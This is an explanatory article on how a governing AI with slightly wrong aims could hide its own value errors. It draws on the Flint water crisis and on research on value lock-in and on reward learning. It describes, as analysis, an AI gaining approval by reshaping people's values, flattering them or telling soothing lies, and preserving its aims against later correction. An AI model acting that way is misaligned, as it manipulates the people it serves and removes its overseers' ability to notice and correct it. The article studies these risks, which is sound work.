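# Self-concealing value errors under a governing AI

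## How a society notices and corrects bad rule

A self-concealing value error is a fault in the aims of a ruling artificial intelligence (AI) whose effects include weakening the signals that would reveal it. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, and draws on older work about how governments learn of their own mistakes. In the central hypothetical case, a society gives lasting authority to an AI whose aims are slightly wrong, and the same AI runs the schools, the news and public persuasion. Over some decades, people may come to approve of the results, including the mistake, until nobody is left who would report it. No country has done this, so the evidence has to come from argument and from cases in which human officials, with much weaker tools, missed or suppressed bad news.

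A governing AI is an AI system to which a society has given lasting authority over public decisions, including schooling, media and public information. A value error is a difference between what the AI aims at and what the people it governs would want if they were well informed and the AI had not influenced them. The correction loop is the series of steps by which people feel a harm, judge it wrong, speak out about it, report it and put it right. An error signal is anything observable that changes when a value error does harm, such as complaints, votes, illness or emigration. An independent vantage point is a judgement or measurement whose result does not depend on the governing AI's influence.

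### The correction loop, link by link

The water supply of Flint, Michigan, is a good example because most of the loop failed there, at different points. Flint had bought Lake Huron water through Detroit since the 1960s. In 2011, with the city government bankrupt, the state's governor appointed the first of several emergency managers to balance its budget. *The Effects of the Flint water crisis on the educational outcomes* reports that residents began receiving water from the Flint River instead on 25 April 2014. The river water was corrosive, and nobody added the chemical that stops such water from drawing lead out of old pipes. Auditors at the federal Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector General (2018) later wrote that inadequate treatment had exposed many residents to lead.

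Before a society can correct bad rule, someone has to feel the harm, and in the Flint water crisis people felt only part of it. Residents complained almost at once about the colour, taste and smell of the water. But Campbell, Greenberg and colleagues (2016), in *A Case Study of Environmental Injustice*, point out that nobody drinking the water could have known of the lead in their blood without a medical test, and that families and doctors would probably have accepted a child's loss of intellectual function as something that had just happened. If the water had looked, tasted and smelled normal, residents would have had nothing to complain about.

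A person can also feel a harm and not think it wrong. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the early stages of a dispute into naming (telling oneself that an experience was injurious), blaming (holding someone at fault for it) and claiming (asking that party for a remedy). Its example of late naming is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who had installed insulation for ten years took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a basis for compensation only when they began to see their condition as a problem. If the people of Flint had thought that brown water was what a poor city gets, they would have felt the harm without blaming anyone or asking for a remedy.

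Flint's residents thought they were being wronged and said so. In 2014 they brought yellowish-brown tap water to city council meetings, as *Addressing Trauma-Informed Principles in Public Health through Training and Practice* recounts. People elsewhere have said much less about greater harm. In *When Water Quality Crises Drive Change*, Khan and Charles (2022) compare Flint with three other cases of poisoned water, the largest of them in Bangladesh, where millions of wells delivered water containing natural arsenic. They quote earlier researchers who found "surprisingly little debate or publicly-expressed anger" there, and they connect the quiet with who the victims were, mostly the rural poor in a centralised state. Felstiner and colleagues add that many people tell a grievance to people close to them but never take it to the party they hold responsible. Fear can also keep people quiet, and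 a separate literature studies what people privately think but publicly deny.

Reporting comes next. The people harmed are rarely the ones who can act, so someone has to tell those who can. According to Michigan Public's *Flint task force report says Gov. Snyder relied on bad information* (2016), the Michigan governor's office kept relying on incorrect information from two state departments through months of citizens' complaints. It changed course only in early October 2015, when the departments acknowledged the extent of the lead problem in Flint's water. In Walkerton, a small Canadian town where bacteria in the water made about 2,300 people ill and killed seven in 2000, the waterworks operator entered false chlorine readings and hid facts from the local health authority. The public inquiry estimated that honest reporting would have prevented 300 to 400 of the illnesses.

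Someone with power then has to act, and knowledge alone does not make them. Auditors concluded that the EPA had the authority and enough information to issue its emergency order for Flint seven months before it did, according to WTKR's *Watchdog says lack of EPA oversight helped cause ‘catastrophic’ Flint water crisis* (2018). Khan and Charles attribute part of the delay in Flint to money, since going back to Detroit's water would cost around $12 million. The emergency managers also had little to lose by waiting. They had replaced the city's own decision-makers, and a task force the governor later set up concluded that this had removed the usual checks and balances.

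*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how AI might erode human influence by small steps, gives two reasons why rulers act on complaints. One is that citizens vote. The other, which the paper suggests may matter more, is that states need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and those people can stop doing so. The paper points to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A governing AI that did most of the state's work would weaken this pressure even if elections continued. The paper offers this as an argument about incentives and has in mind many AI systems spreading through an economy, but the reasoning carries over to a single governing AI without much change.

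Most of the loss happens at the start of the loop, before anyone complains. Felstiner and colleagues hold that only a small fraction of injurious experiences become disputes, mostly because people do not perceive an injury, or perceive one and blame nobody. They conclude that reforms such as small claims courts and free legal services may mainly help people who already have a dispute. Complaints offices and elections have the same weakness, because they collect only judgements that people have already formed.

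### How outsiders found the lead

Flint got its old water back in October 2015 largely because some people could check the water, or its effects, without going through the officials in charge of it. Engineers at the local General Motors plant noticed rust spots on newly machined parts. The company complained, in October 2014 according to *Vicarious structural racism and infant health disparities in Michigan*, and moved the plant to another supply. State tests had found no contaminant at a level that called for action. In August 2015 residents working with academic scientists ran their own tests and found lead above the legal action level of 15 parts per billion. One of the scientists, Marc Edwards of Virginia Tech, had argued for years that the EPA's sampling instructions led to underestimates. Then Mona Hanna-Attisha, a local paediatrician, compared children's blood tests from before and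 after the city switched its water supply. The share with elevated lead almost doubled across her sample, and rose from 4 per cent to 10.6 per cent in the areas with the most lead in the water.

Her finding came during a longer decline. The share of young children in Flint with elevated blood lead fell from 5.42 to 1.85 per cent between 2011 and 2019, with a temporary rise in June to August 2014, according to *Did a Nocebo Effect Contribute to the Rise in Special Education Enrollment*. (A nocebo effect is harm that comes from expecting harm.) An official who looked only at the long trend would have seen children getting healthier and missed the temporary rise. If parents and teachers who expect damage find more of it, as the paper's title suggests they might, then special education enrolment is a less independent signal than blood lead.

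### What an AI system optimises

Engineers make most present-day AI systems by training. They choose a score, such as how highly human raters mark the system's answers, and a procedure repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers to raise it. A system optimises something when this process has pushed it towards outputs that increase that thing. The score is always an incomplete stand-in for what the engineers care about. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that machine learning will improve our ability to "get what we can measure". Training can also go wrong by leaving the system with an aim that merely coincided with a high score while the engineers were watching.

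People make the same mistake without AI. In Bangladesh, a government department and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, built wells to reduce diarrhoea among people who drank contaminated surface water. By the early 1990s the country had an estimated 2.5 million shallow wells, and officials counted 95 per cent of the population as supplied with safe water. The programme had succeeded by its own definition of safe water, but that definition left out arsenic. Researchers later estimated that 35 million people were exposed to arsenic concentrations above the national limit.

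Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. This works well enough for a chatbot or a tax office, but it is a poor test for a governing AI, which could satisfy people's wants perfectly by changing them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in a footnote, noting that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them. To avoid the problem, the definition of a value error given above compares the AI's aims with what people would want if the AI had not influenced them. However, nobody can directly observe what people would have wanted.

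Authority magnifies small errors, partly because they add up over many decisions. Suppose a thousand officials each make one decision that is off by one unit, in random directions. Their errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 32 units (the square root of a thousand). If a single system makes all thousand decisions and is off by one unit in the same direction each time, the total is a thousand. Real officials share prejudices, so the true gap is smaller, but the single system's total error is still larger. Imagine a governing AI that gives public calm slightly more weight than citizens would. It postpones a divisive referendum, drops a quarrelsome book from the syllabus, and approves the less argumentative of two editors. Anyone could defend each decision. Citizens who noticed the tilt could not leave their government as easily as they could switch from a news app with the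 same tilt.

It seems a governing AI could be far better than human officials at finding the things it already counts as harms. One that tested every child's blood each month would have caught the lead poisoning in Flint long before any paediatrician did. But no amount of monitoring would reveal an error in the AI's values, because the AI would use those same values to decide what counts as harm.

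### False belief, changed value and silence

Three hypothetical residents of Flint in September 2015 have not complained about their tap water. Anna saw the mayor drink it on the local news and believes it is safe. Ben knows about the lead but no longer minds, because he has come to think that balancing the budget justifies slowing children's mental development. Carla knows and minds, but keeps quiet because she works for the city.

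Anna, Ben and Carla look identical in the complaints file. Anna is wrong about the facts. She cares about children's health as much as she ever did, so a laboratory result would bring her to the next council meeting. Carla still cares about children's health too, but she needs a safe way to express it, such as a secret ballot. Ben's values have changed. He already has the laboratory result, and he would vote for the river water even in a secret ballot.

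Real cases are often harder to sort. The shipyard workers may not have known that their breathlessness was a disease with an avoidable cause, or they may not have minded being breathless. Felstiner and colleagues separate these possibilities in principle, asking both why people who perceive an experience similarly value it differently and why people who value an experience similarly perceive it differently. In practice, the test is to give people the facts, make it safe to object, and see whether the objection comes back. The workers' objection did, which suggests that they had held the value all along. If it does not come back, the value has probably changed, though not necessarily for the worse, since people have given up many values that deserved to be abandoned.

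A governing AI that controls information could produce all of these conditions, and one might lead to another. Children whose parents wrongly believed the water was safe may grow up unable to see why anybody used to worry about lead.

### Why some errors need no one to point them out

When a harvest fails or a train crashes, the judging link of the loop works because people recognize the harm as bad whatever they learned at school. The main question is how fast the harm shows. The bacteria in Walkerton made people ill within days, and the province set up its inquiry in about three weeks. Arsenic takes six to nine years to mark the skin, and Khan and Charles count 13 to 20 years from the first identified Bangladeshi patients to a substantial response. These four cases were chosen by hand and cannot establish a law, and one is a counterexample. Legionella, a bacterium that causes severe pneumonia,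 also broke out in Flint. Its incubation period is days, yet officials waited a year after ordering an investigation before they told the public.

Even arsenic poisoning eventually becomes visible, including to people far from the government responsible. In the mid to late 1980s, a doctor in West Bengal, India, identified several patients with arsenic poisoning, some of them from Bangladesh, ruled out other causes and traced the poison to well water. Bangladesh officially recognised the problem in 1993. The doctor could find it because skin lesions look the same in both countries, and because he and his patients agreed that they were bad.

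Errors of value lack that last support. Felstiner and colleagues define an injurious experience as any experience that the person who has it disvalues. By this definition, the poisoning of Ben's children is no longer an injury to him. They also suggest a way to count victims who do not know that they are victims. If a given dose of radiation causes cancer in 30 per cent of those exposed, and only 10 per cent know that they are ill, then another 20 per cent are ill without knowing it. The method works because the expected rate does not depend on what the victims believe. If a governing AI has slowly taught people not to care about arguing with their rulers, or about being left alone, there is no lesion to find and no known rate to compare with. The people best placed to notice the loss are those who still care about what was lost. Kulveit and colleagues face the same obstacle in measuring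 whether a society still serves its members, and say that for many such systems we lack "external reference points".

Some value errors would still be noticeable. An error that left people hungry, sick or desperate to emigrate would produce signals that schooling could not easily suppress. The errors hardest to notice are those that leave people fed, healthy and content, and it is an open question how many there are.

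The next section gives the full argument that a governing AI's value errors hide themselves. Three sections then examine the judging link. They cover AI systems rewarded for approval, the power of schools, media and chatbots over values, and deference to an AI that is usually right. Other sections examine voicing, through private dissent, and reporting, through the false figures of the Great Leap famine, Soviet industry and Chernobyl. Judging can also fail when people forget what has been lost, and slow harms are harder both to feel and to act on in time. The sections on welfare measures, on tracing value change and on telling moral progress from drift look for independent vantage points, and the section on fiction considers societies in which the whole loop has stopped.

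## The argument that a governing AI's value errors hide themselves

In the earlier example, a governing AI gives public calm slightly more weight than its citizens would. In its first year, some people resent the postponed referendum and the missing book. Whether the error hides itself depends on whether that resentment fades over the next fifty years. Several writers have stated parts of the argument that it would, and the combined argument is as follows.

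1. The AI's aims contain a small value error.
2. The AI keeps its authority, and the same aims, for a long time.
3. Its schools, news and persuasion move people's values towards those aims.
4. People judge the AI's rule by the values they hold at the time.
5. Nobody outside the AI's influence can both see the error and get it corrected.

If all five hold, objections fade while the error stays the same size, and eventually nobody is in a position to object. This can happen without anyone lying and without the AI planning to hide its mistake.

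### What has to be true

The premise that an AI's aims would be slightly wrong is easy to believe, but it assumes that there is some fact about what people would have wanted without the AI. The online essay *AI models inherently alter “human values”* gives a reason to doubt this. In its example, Gail starts using a video site with a casual interest in archery. Even a recommender that captured Gail's original interests perfectly would change them, and three months later Gail is preparing for a tournament. A friend's suggestions would have changed Gail too. If every exchange alters what people value, their values could have developed in many ways without the AI, and an error has to be a departure from most of those ways.

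The AI also has to stay in charge long enough for its value errors to become hidden. Regular elections might prevent this if enough voters objected during the first few terms. After that, citizens might no longer want to dismiss the AI, even if they still had the right to.

The most demanding premise is that values move towards the AI's aims, not just that they change. If the AI's schools left children with values scattered at random, some of those children would dislike its rule more than their parents did. The classic account of how rulers might win people over is *Power: A Radical View* (1974), by the political theorist Steven Lukes. Political scientists studying local government in New Haven had measured power by who won open disputes. Their critics, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, replied that the powerful can also keep a dispute off the agenda. Lukes added that they can stop it from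 arising, by shaping what people believe and want "in such a way that they accept their role". A governing AI could win a referendum on its own powers, postpone the referendum, or bring up a generation that sees no need for one. Lukes (2012) wrote that the powerful may shape beliefs and wants unintentionally, and in ways hidden even from themselves.

A governing AI might change people's values by choosing textbooks and editors that suit its aims. People also tend to stop wanting what they think they cannot have, which the philosopher Jon Elster calls adaptive preference. If engineers train the AI on human approval, it may gain from changing what people approve of, which is the subject of the next section.

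Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, argued in 2018 that even an "aligned" AI could corrupt human values without intending to. Machine-learning systems often behave badly on inputs unlike those they trained on, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. An AI could put people in new situations faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or offer them pleasures that part of them cannot resist. While trying to help, it could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai treated deliberate manipulation as a separate problem, and thought manipulating people was easier than protecting them from manipulation, because a manipulator can check whether the target now holds the intended view, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information.

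Most of Dai's examples show people's values going wrong, but not in the AI's favour. For example, a population addicted to better video games might still hate censorship. Persuasive arguments better fit the claim that value errors hide themselves, since an AI with mistaken aims will mostly produce arguments for those aims.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) builds a theory on the premise that people judge by their current values. It starts from the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that AI could erode human influence over the economy, the state and culture, and argues that losing influence over culture is the most dangerous of the three because the loss is "self-concealing". People notice when they cannot find work, but if culture changes what they want, they may never feel that they have lost anything. Sahoo uses "memetic capture" for a process in which AI systems displace people from making,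 choosing, passing on and contesting their culture, until people can no longer recognise that this has happened.

Sahoo's contrast is too sharp. People in Flint could not see the lead in their water, and many parents complain about what schools teach. Sahoo also offers no measurements. But the idea is right about the later stages of a change, when few people remember the alternative. Even then, a person can ask where a value came from. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a test of this kind, which is to check whether people accept an authority only because it taught them to.

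Outsiders are the last obstacle to a governing AI's value errors staying hidden. Kulveit and colleagues describe a rough historical safeguard: ideas and customs that badly damaged the communities holding them tended to disappear, because those communities lost out to others. The safeguard weakens if AI systems can keep an idea going without healthy human communities. It was never much use against mild errors, since a society that cares a little too much about calm may compete perfectly well.

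Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the economy, the state and culture can't be relied on to keep one another in check, because the links between them can spread harm as easily as correct it. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. If citizens ask the state to protect their culture from AI, they give the state more power over how they understand the world. This problem would be worse under a governing AI, because the same system would direct both the state and the culture.

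### A toy model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. People's values start at 0 on a line, and the AI's aim is fixed at 10. Values move towards that aim at a rate k, so at k = 0.1 they close about a tenth of the remaining gap each year. The level of complaint equals the remaining gap, so after t years it is 10 × e^(−kt). It halves every 0.69/k years, which is about 7 years at k = 0.1 and about 35 years at k = 0.02.

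| Years of AI rule | Complaint at k = 0.1 | Complaint at k = 0.02 | Distance of the AI's aim from the original values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 35 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 70 | 0.01 | 2.5 | 10 |

An official who saw only the complaints would think the AI was improving, because complaints would have fallen in exactly the same way if engineers had been correcting the AI's aim by a tenth of the error each year. Total complaint is also limited, and at k = 0.1 it can never exceed 100 units, however long the AI rules. Total harm, judged by the original values, grows by 10 units a year and passes 100 units after ten years.

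Suppose institutions correct the AI once complaint has stayed above 5 for 20 years. At k = 0.02, complaint takes about 35 years to fall to 5, so they correct the AI in year 20. At k = 0.1, it takes about 7 years, so they never do. If the AI's aim were 40 units away instead of 10, complaint would take almost 21 years to fall to 5 even at k = 0.1, and the institutions would still correct the AI in year 20. So in this model, errors survive when they are small and the AI changes people quickly.

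The model cannot show that values would move towards the AI's aim, because that movement is one of its assumptions. It also represents the whole population's values as a single point. In a real society some people's values would hardly change, and a stubborn minority could go on complaining for generations. Whether anyone acted on their complaints would depend on how the majority regarded them.

### What could make the result permanent

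Nothing in the model disturbs the AI's aim, but human institutions rarely keep the same aims for a century. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is about whether AI could change that. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They define a feature of the world as locked in once uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run has fallen sharply.

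Finnveden and colleagues describe several ways for an institution run by AGI to preserve its values. It could store them in many places and use digital error correction, which detects and repairs copying mistakes. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original AI, with values unchanged by later experience. It could also put the same question to many copies and follow the majority. At the extreme, it could block any line of thought that might change its values, which would mean halting progress in philosophy. If such an institution also dominated the world militarily and economically, they argue, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years.

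These methods would preserve a mistaken value as faithfully as a correct one. Error correction compares a copy with the original, so it cannot find a fault in the original. The fresh copy would have the same slight preference for calm as its predecessor, and so would every copy in the vote.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such institutions are feasible, and they point out that nobody yet knows how to align an AGI. They also allow that almost nobody might want to set up an institution that its founders could not later change. This is less reassuring if the AI's value errors hide themselves, because the founders could leave a way to change the AI and their grandchildren could see no reason to use it. William MacAskill similarly argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) against defining lock-in as a state from which nobody can escape, since in some of the most important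 cases the people in power could change course but won't.

In MacAskill's account, societies have kept changing because rulers die, they cannot fix the values of the next generation, and foreign rivals and new inventions upset their plans. He argues that advanced AI could remove each of these sources of change. People may become able to choose the preferences of the beings they create, perhaps including their own children. He expects that the population of a dictatorship after AGI would probably endorse its leader, because someone would have designed them to. In the toy model this would mean a very large k, since values would change at birth, leaving little for schooling to alter.

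A government need not have the power to do all this at the outset. MacAskill describes one that can secure its position for only 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A governing AI might get the same effect from public approval, if each decade of schooling under it made voters more likely to renew its authority for another. MacAskill does not claim to be confident that such events will occur. He and the three lock-in researchers also think stability could be good, since it could protect liberal democracy as well as tyranny.

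If objections are loudest at the start, a society should set its safeguards then. Sahoo proposes that assemblies of citizens, chosen by lot, make binding rules for each type of cultural AI before anyone deploys it. Sahoo also proposes an index of how much of a country's culture people still make, select and discuss with one another. Counting who made a film does not depend on whether audiences approve of it, so the index would keep working after complaints had stopped. But it would measure the AI's influence, and a country could score badly without having adopted worse values.

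### Objections

One objection is that nothing could count against the argument, because it treats complaints as evidence of an error and contentment as evidence of a hidden one. The political scientist Nelson Polsby raised this problem about theories of class in 1963. He argued that if analysts may decide what a group's real interests are, they can accuse the group of false consciousness whenever it disagrees with them. Lukes defends the idea of real interests, but he concedes that people's interests are multiple and conflicting, and that the powerful can also serve the interests of others, as good teachers do. So a governing AI could change people's values without making any error. People's contentment under such an AI would not be evidence of an error, and would be only weak evidence that there wasn't one. To show a value error, someone would need to estimate what people would have wanted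 without the AI, using a method that could also show that the AI had made no error.

In replies to Dai, other AI safety researchers objected that people can reason explicitly as well as react. They argued that careful reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in, and that it should expose many arguments that merely sound good. Dai answered that reasoning can go wrong for a long time, that perhaps only a few people would ever reason their way to the right answer, and that a powerful enough system could probably find arguments that fool careful thinkers too.

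Reasoning weakens the premise that AI influence moves people's values, to the extent that the influence works through false claims and bad arguments. It weakens the premise less once a person's starting points have changed. Ben, the hypothetical Flint resident who thinks a balanced budget justifies slowing children's development, may be reasoning well from what he now cares about. One proposal in the replies was to leave the problem to later researchers with better tools, but under a governing AI those researchers would have been educated in its schools.

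The anthropologist James Scott would deny that people's values change much. He studied slavery, serfdom, untouchability and prison camps, and concluded that dominated people resist constantly and only pretend to consent in public. If that were true of people under a governing AI, a secret ballot would reveal their objections. Lukes gives a contrary example from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who described women in India so dependent on men that they could lack any sense of being wronged. Both kinds of case exist, and expecting either one everywhere seems wrong to me.

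The people Scott studied also lived under masters who used force and took their labour. Citizens whom an AI keeps safe and well fed would have less to resist. Elster doubts that rulers can produce willing compliance, and thinks that people adjust their own wishes to what seems possible. That would hide an error just as well, because people would complain less whether they or their rulers had changed their wishes.

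The broadest criticism is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios of AI risk, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, contain only feedback that makes matters worse. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to recent hunger strikes and union action over AI. He also cites reactance, the psychological finding that people become motivated to win back a freedom they value when they feel someone is taking it away.

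Early resistance would undermine the assumption that the AI's authority lasts, because people might refuse to give it power or might soon take it back. But the Luddites were defending wages they already cared about, whereas an AI's slightly excessive concern for calm would put nobody out of work. Reactance, the urge to resist threats to one's freedom, also works only while people notice the pressure and still value the freedom.

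The toy model can include backlash that pushes values away from the AI's aim at a rate of 0.03 a year. Complaint then grows by about 1 per cent a year if the AI's influence is 0.02, but still halves about every 10 years if its influence is 0.1. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on which rate is larger, and nobody has measured either for a governing AI. Jedlička accepts that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt, but adds in a footnote that a sufficiently advanced AI might foresee or steer such unrest.

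His point about differences between countries is a stronger objection. The United States, the European Union and China have different laws and institutions, and he expects AI to spread through them at different speeds and in different forms. If so, some people would remain outside any one governing AI's influence, contrary to the fifth premise. A foreign observer could not point to physical evidence of the error, as the doctor in West Bengal could point to skin lesions caused by arsenic, and citizens who had stopped caring about referendums might not mind being told so. The foreigner's own values might also be mistaken. Still, neighbouring countries with a similar past and no governing AI would give some idea of how the citizens' values might otherwise have developed. For the error to stay completely hidden, the AI would have to govern or influence those countries too, or its citizens would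 have to stop listening to people there.

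## Why an AI rewarded for approval gains by changing people

If engineers trained a governing AI to win approval, its training would reward it for changing people's values. An approval score rises when a system does more of what people like, and it rises just as much when people come to like what the system already does.

### When actions change the person who gives the score

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions the system can take, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a set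 number of steps, called the horizon. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and no move can change what counts as a win.

When a system is rewarded for a person's approval, its actions can change what that person approves of. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by extending the Markov decision process (MDP). Their Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) adds a set of "cognitive states" the person could be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as beliefs, preferences and emotions, and each one has its own reward function. An action affects both the world and the person's next cognitive state, so it can change the reward that a given event earns.

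In the main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob naturally dislikes conspiracy theories and rates the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure at +100. If the system does nothing, Bob returns to his natural state.

Suppose that doing nothing earns zero, and that each step earns whatever Bob thinks of it at the time. One exposure then earns −100, two earn 0 and three earn +100. Over H steps the total is 100 × (H − 2), so turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist pays once the horizon exceeds two steps. The totals look very different if one version of Bob judges every step:

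| Number of exposures | Bob judges each step at the time | Bob at the end judges every step | Bob at the start judges every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | +100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | +200 | −200 |
| 3 | +100 | +300 | −300 |
| 10 | +800 | +1,000 | −1,000 |

The numbers are invented, but if Bob disliked the first exposure more, the AI would still gain by influencing him, only later. If he rated that exposure at −1,000, the total would turn positive at the twelfth step.

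Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose a person has two possible cognitive states, old and new, and the system can permanently move them from old to new. If the system could earn a higher long-run average reward per step from the new self than it ever could from the old self without making the change, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the change. This is because the system gives up reward once to change the person and earns more at every step afterwards.

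The theorem assumes that the new self is easier to please, which may often be false, and it doesn't show whether the change is bad for the person. But it implies that early resentment does little to deter a system trained on long-run approval. If engineers rewarded a governing AI for total approval over fifty years, a school reform that one generation of parents hated could easily gain more approval later than it lost at first.

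Shorter horizons would remove this incentive but create others. A misleading headline gets a click today but reduces trust later, so a recommender system that optimizes only one step ahead will choose it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid such clickbait. A governing AI rewarded only for this week's approval would have no incentive to slowly re-educate the public, but it would benefit from telling a soothing lie.

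### Whose approval should count

The mathematics alone can't determine whether Bob's change is bad, because every number could be the same if the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano practice, which a child hates at first and later loves. Someone therefore has to choose which version of the person judges the change, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making that choice.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | How it fails |
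|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, as they are then | Over long horizons it pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so any influence the final self accepts is allowed |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It locks in the starting values, and can still lead to influence and misery |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would probably have been at each moment without the AI | It gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still reward influence |
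| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the AI leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | It may permit little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Quick influence such as clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Someone has to pick the set, and pursuing it can still push the person away from it |
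| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could come about | Doing nothing may be the only policy that passes |

The objective in Bob's case is real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come closest to this objective. Each click comes from the user as they are at that moment, after any changes caused by what the system has already shown them.

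There is a good reason to use final reward, since people often judge better with hindsight. But consider Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If engineers have trained the assistant to maximise her eventual satisfaction, it may do best by soothing her worries about health. Alice ends up eating fast food and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified when she made the request. With real-time reward, the AI loses 100 at the start for converting Bob. With final reward there is no penalty, because the evaluation ignores the preferences of the Bob who hated it, and the AI can gain from influencing people even over a single step.

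If a constitution judged a governing AI by a single referendum in its fiftieth year of rule, protests in the first year would not count, and the AI would have fifty years to influence the voters.

Engineers already train chatbots with something close to final reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a chatbot's finished answers, engineers train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the model scores highly. The raters judge each answer after reading it, so their judgments reflect any effect it has had on them. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may help explain why chatbots flatter people and hide information from them.

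Judging an AI by people's initial preferences stops it from changing the standard by which it is scored, but leads to what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when engineers recorded his preferences, the AI's best policy is to keep him one, and to pull him back if he recovers. Recording his preferences again every year may not help, since by then he may just repeat that he likes conspiracy theories.

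Satisfying a fixed set of preferences can also make a person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that served his original ambition would coax him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Lock-in under a governing AI can also produce a value error where none existed. Suppose engineers recorded a society's values perfectly in the first year and the AI served them faithfully. Without the AI, people's values would have kept changing, but its aims would stay fixed, so they would drift further from what people would otherwise have wanted. A country that had done this in 1900 might still deny women the vote, and its schools might have taught women to agree with this.

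Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid this by using a no-influence comparison, an estimate of how people's values would have developed without the AI. This target is close to the definition of a value error, but a governing AI that pursued it could still change people along the way. For example, if Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet, serving that wish would still turn him into someone who hated it. Privileged reward has the same problem, and also requires somebody to say which preferences are correct, such as those the person would hold after ideal reflection.

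### The veto of every possible self

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which a policy has if every version of the person that could come about would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, ParetoUD picks one that cannot be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues designed it to allow some influence, because teaching and therapy are supposed to change people. It permits such a change when the person before it and the person after it would both be glad of it.

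In Bob's case, the conspiracy theories fail because natural Bob rates them at −100 each, and only doing nothing passes. The piano lessons also fail, because the objection of the child who hates practice is enough to block them. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule may often forbid everything except doing nothing, and suggest that designers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

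The rule causes a stranger problem when it covers a whole society, because it gives a veto to every self that *could* exist, including selves that only bad government would create. Suppose ten years of propaganda could turn a citizen into someone who hated all public disagreement. That possible self could veto the AI funding an opposition newspaper, even if the AI had never broadcast any propaganda.

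Doing nothing is also hard to define for a government. If an AI runs the schools, the alternative might be closed schools, schools under human officials, or schools as they were before the AI took over, and a policy might be better than one of these and worse than another. Carroll and colleagues assume that an inaction policy exists but acknowledge that it is hard to define in practice. They also assume that the designers know everyone's preferences and how these would change. They reasonably argue that this makes their conclusion stronger, since the problem of choosing between a person's selves remains even with perfect information.

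Their examples are deliberately simple and prove only that each objective can fail. They leave open the empirical questions of how often real people become easier to please when an AI system influences them and whether training would find the influence that increases reward.

### What people reward in practice

Some evidence comes from ordinary chatbot use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. A Claude model rated the conversations, and more than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's,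 which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

The most common kind of severe case, in which the chatbot could seriously distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1 per cent of those about software development. The distortion came more often from agreement than from invented facts. Users brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, the chatbot confirmed it, and users built on the confirmation.

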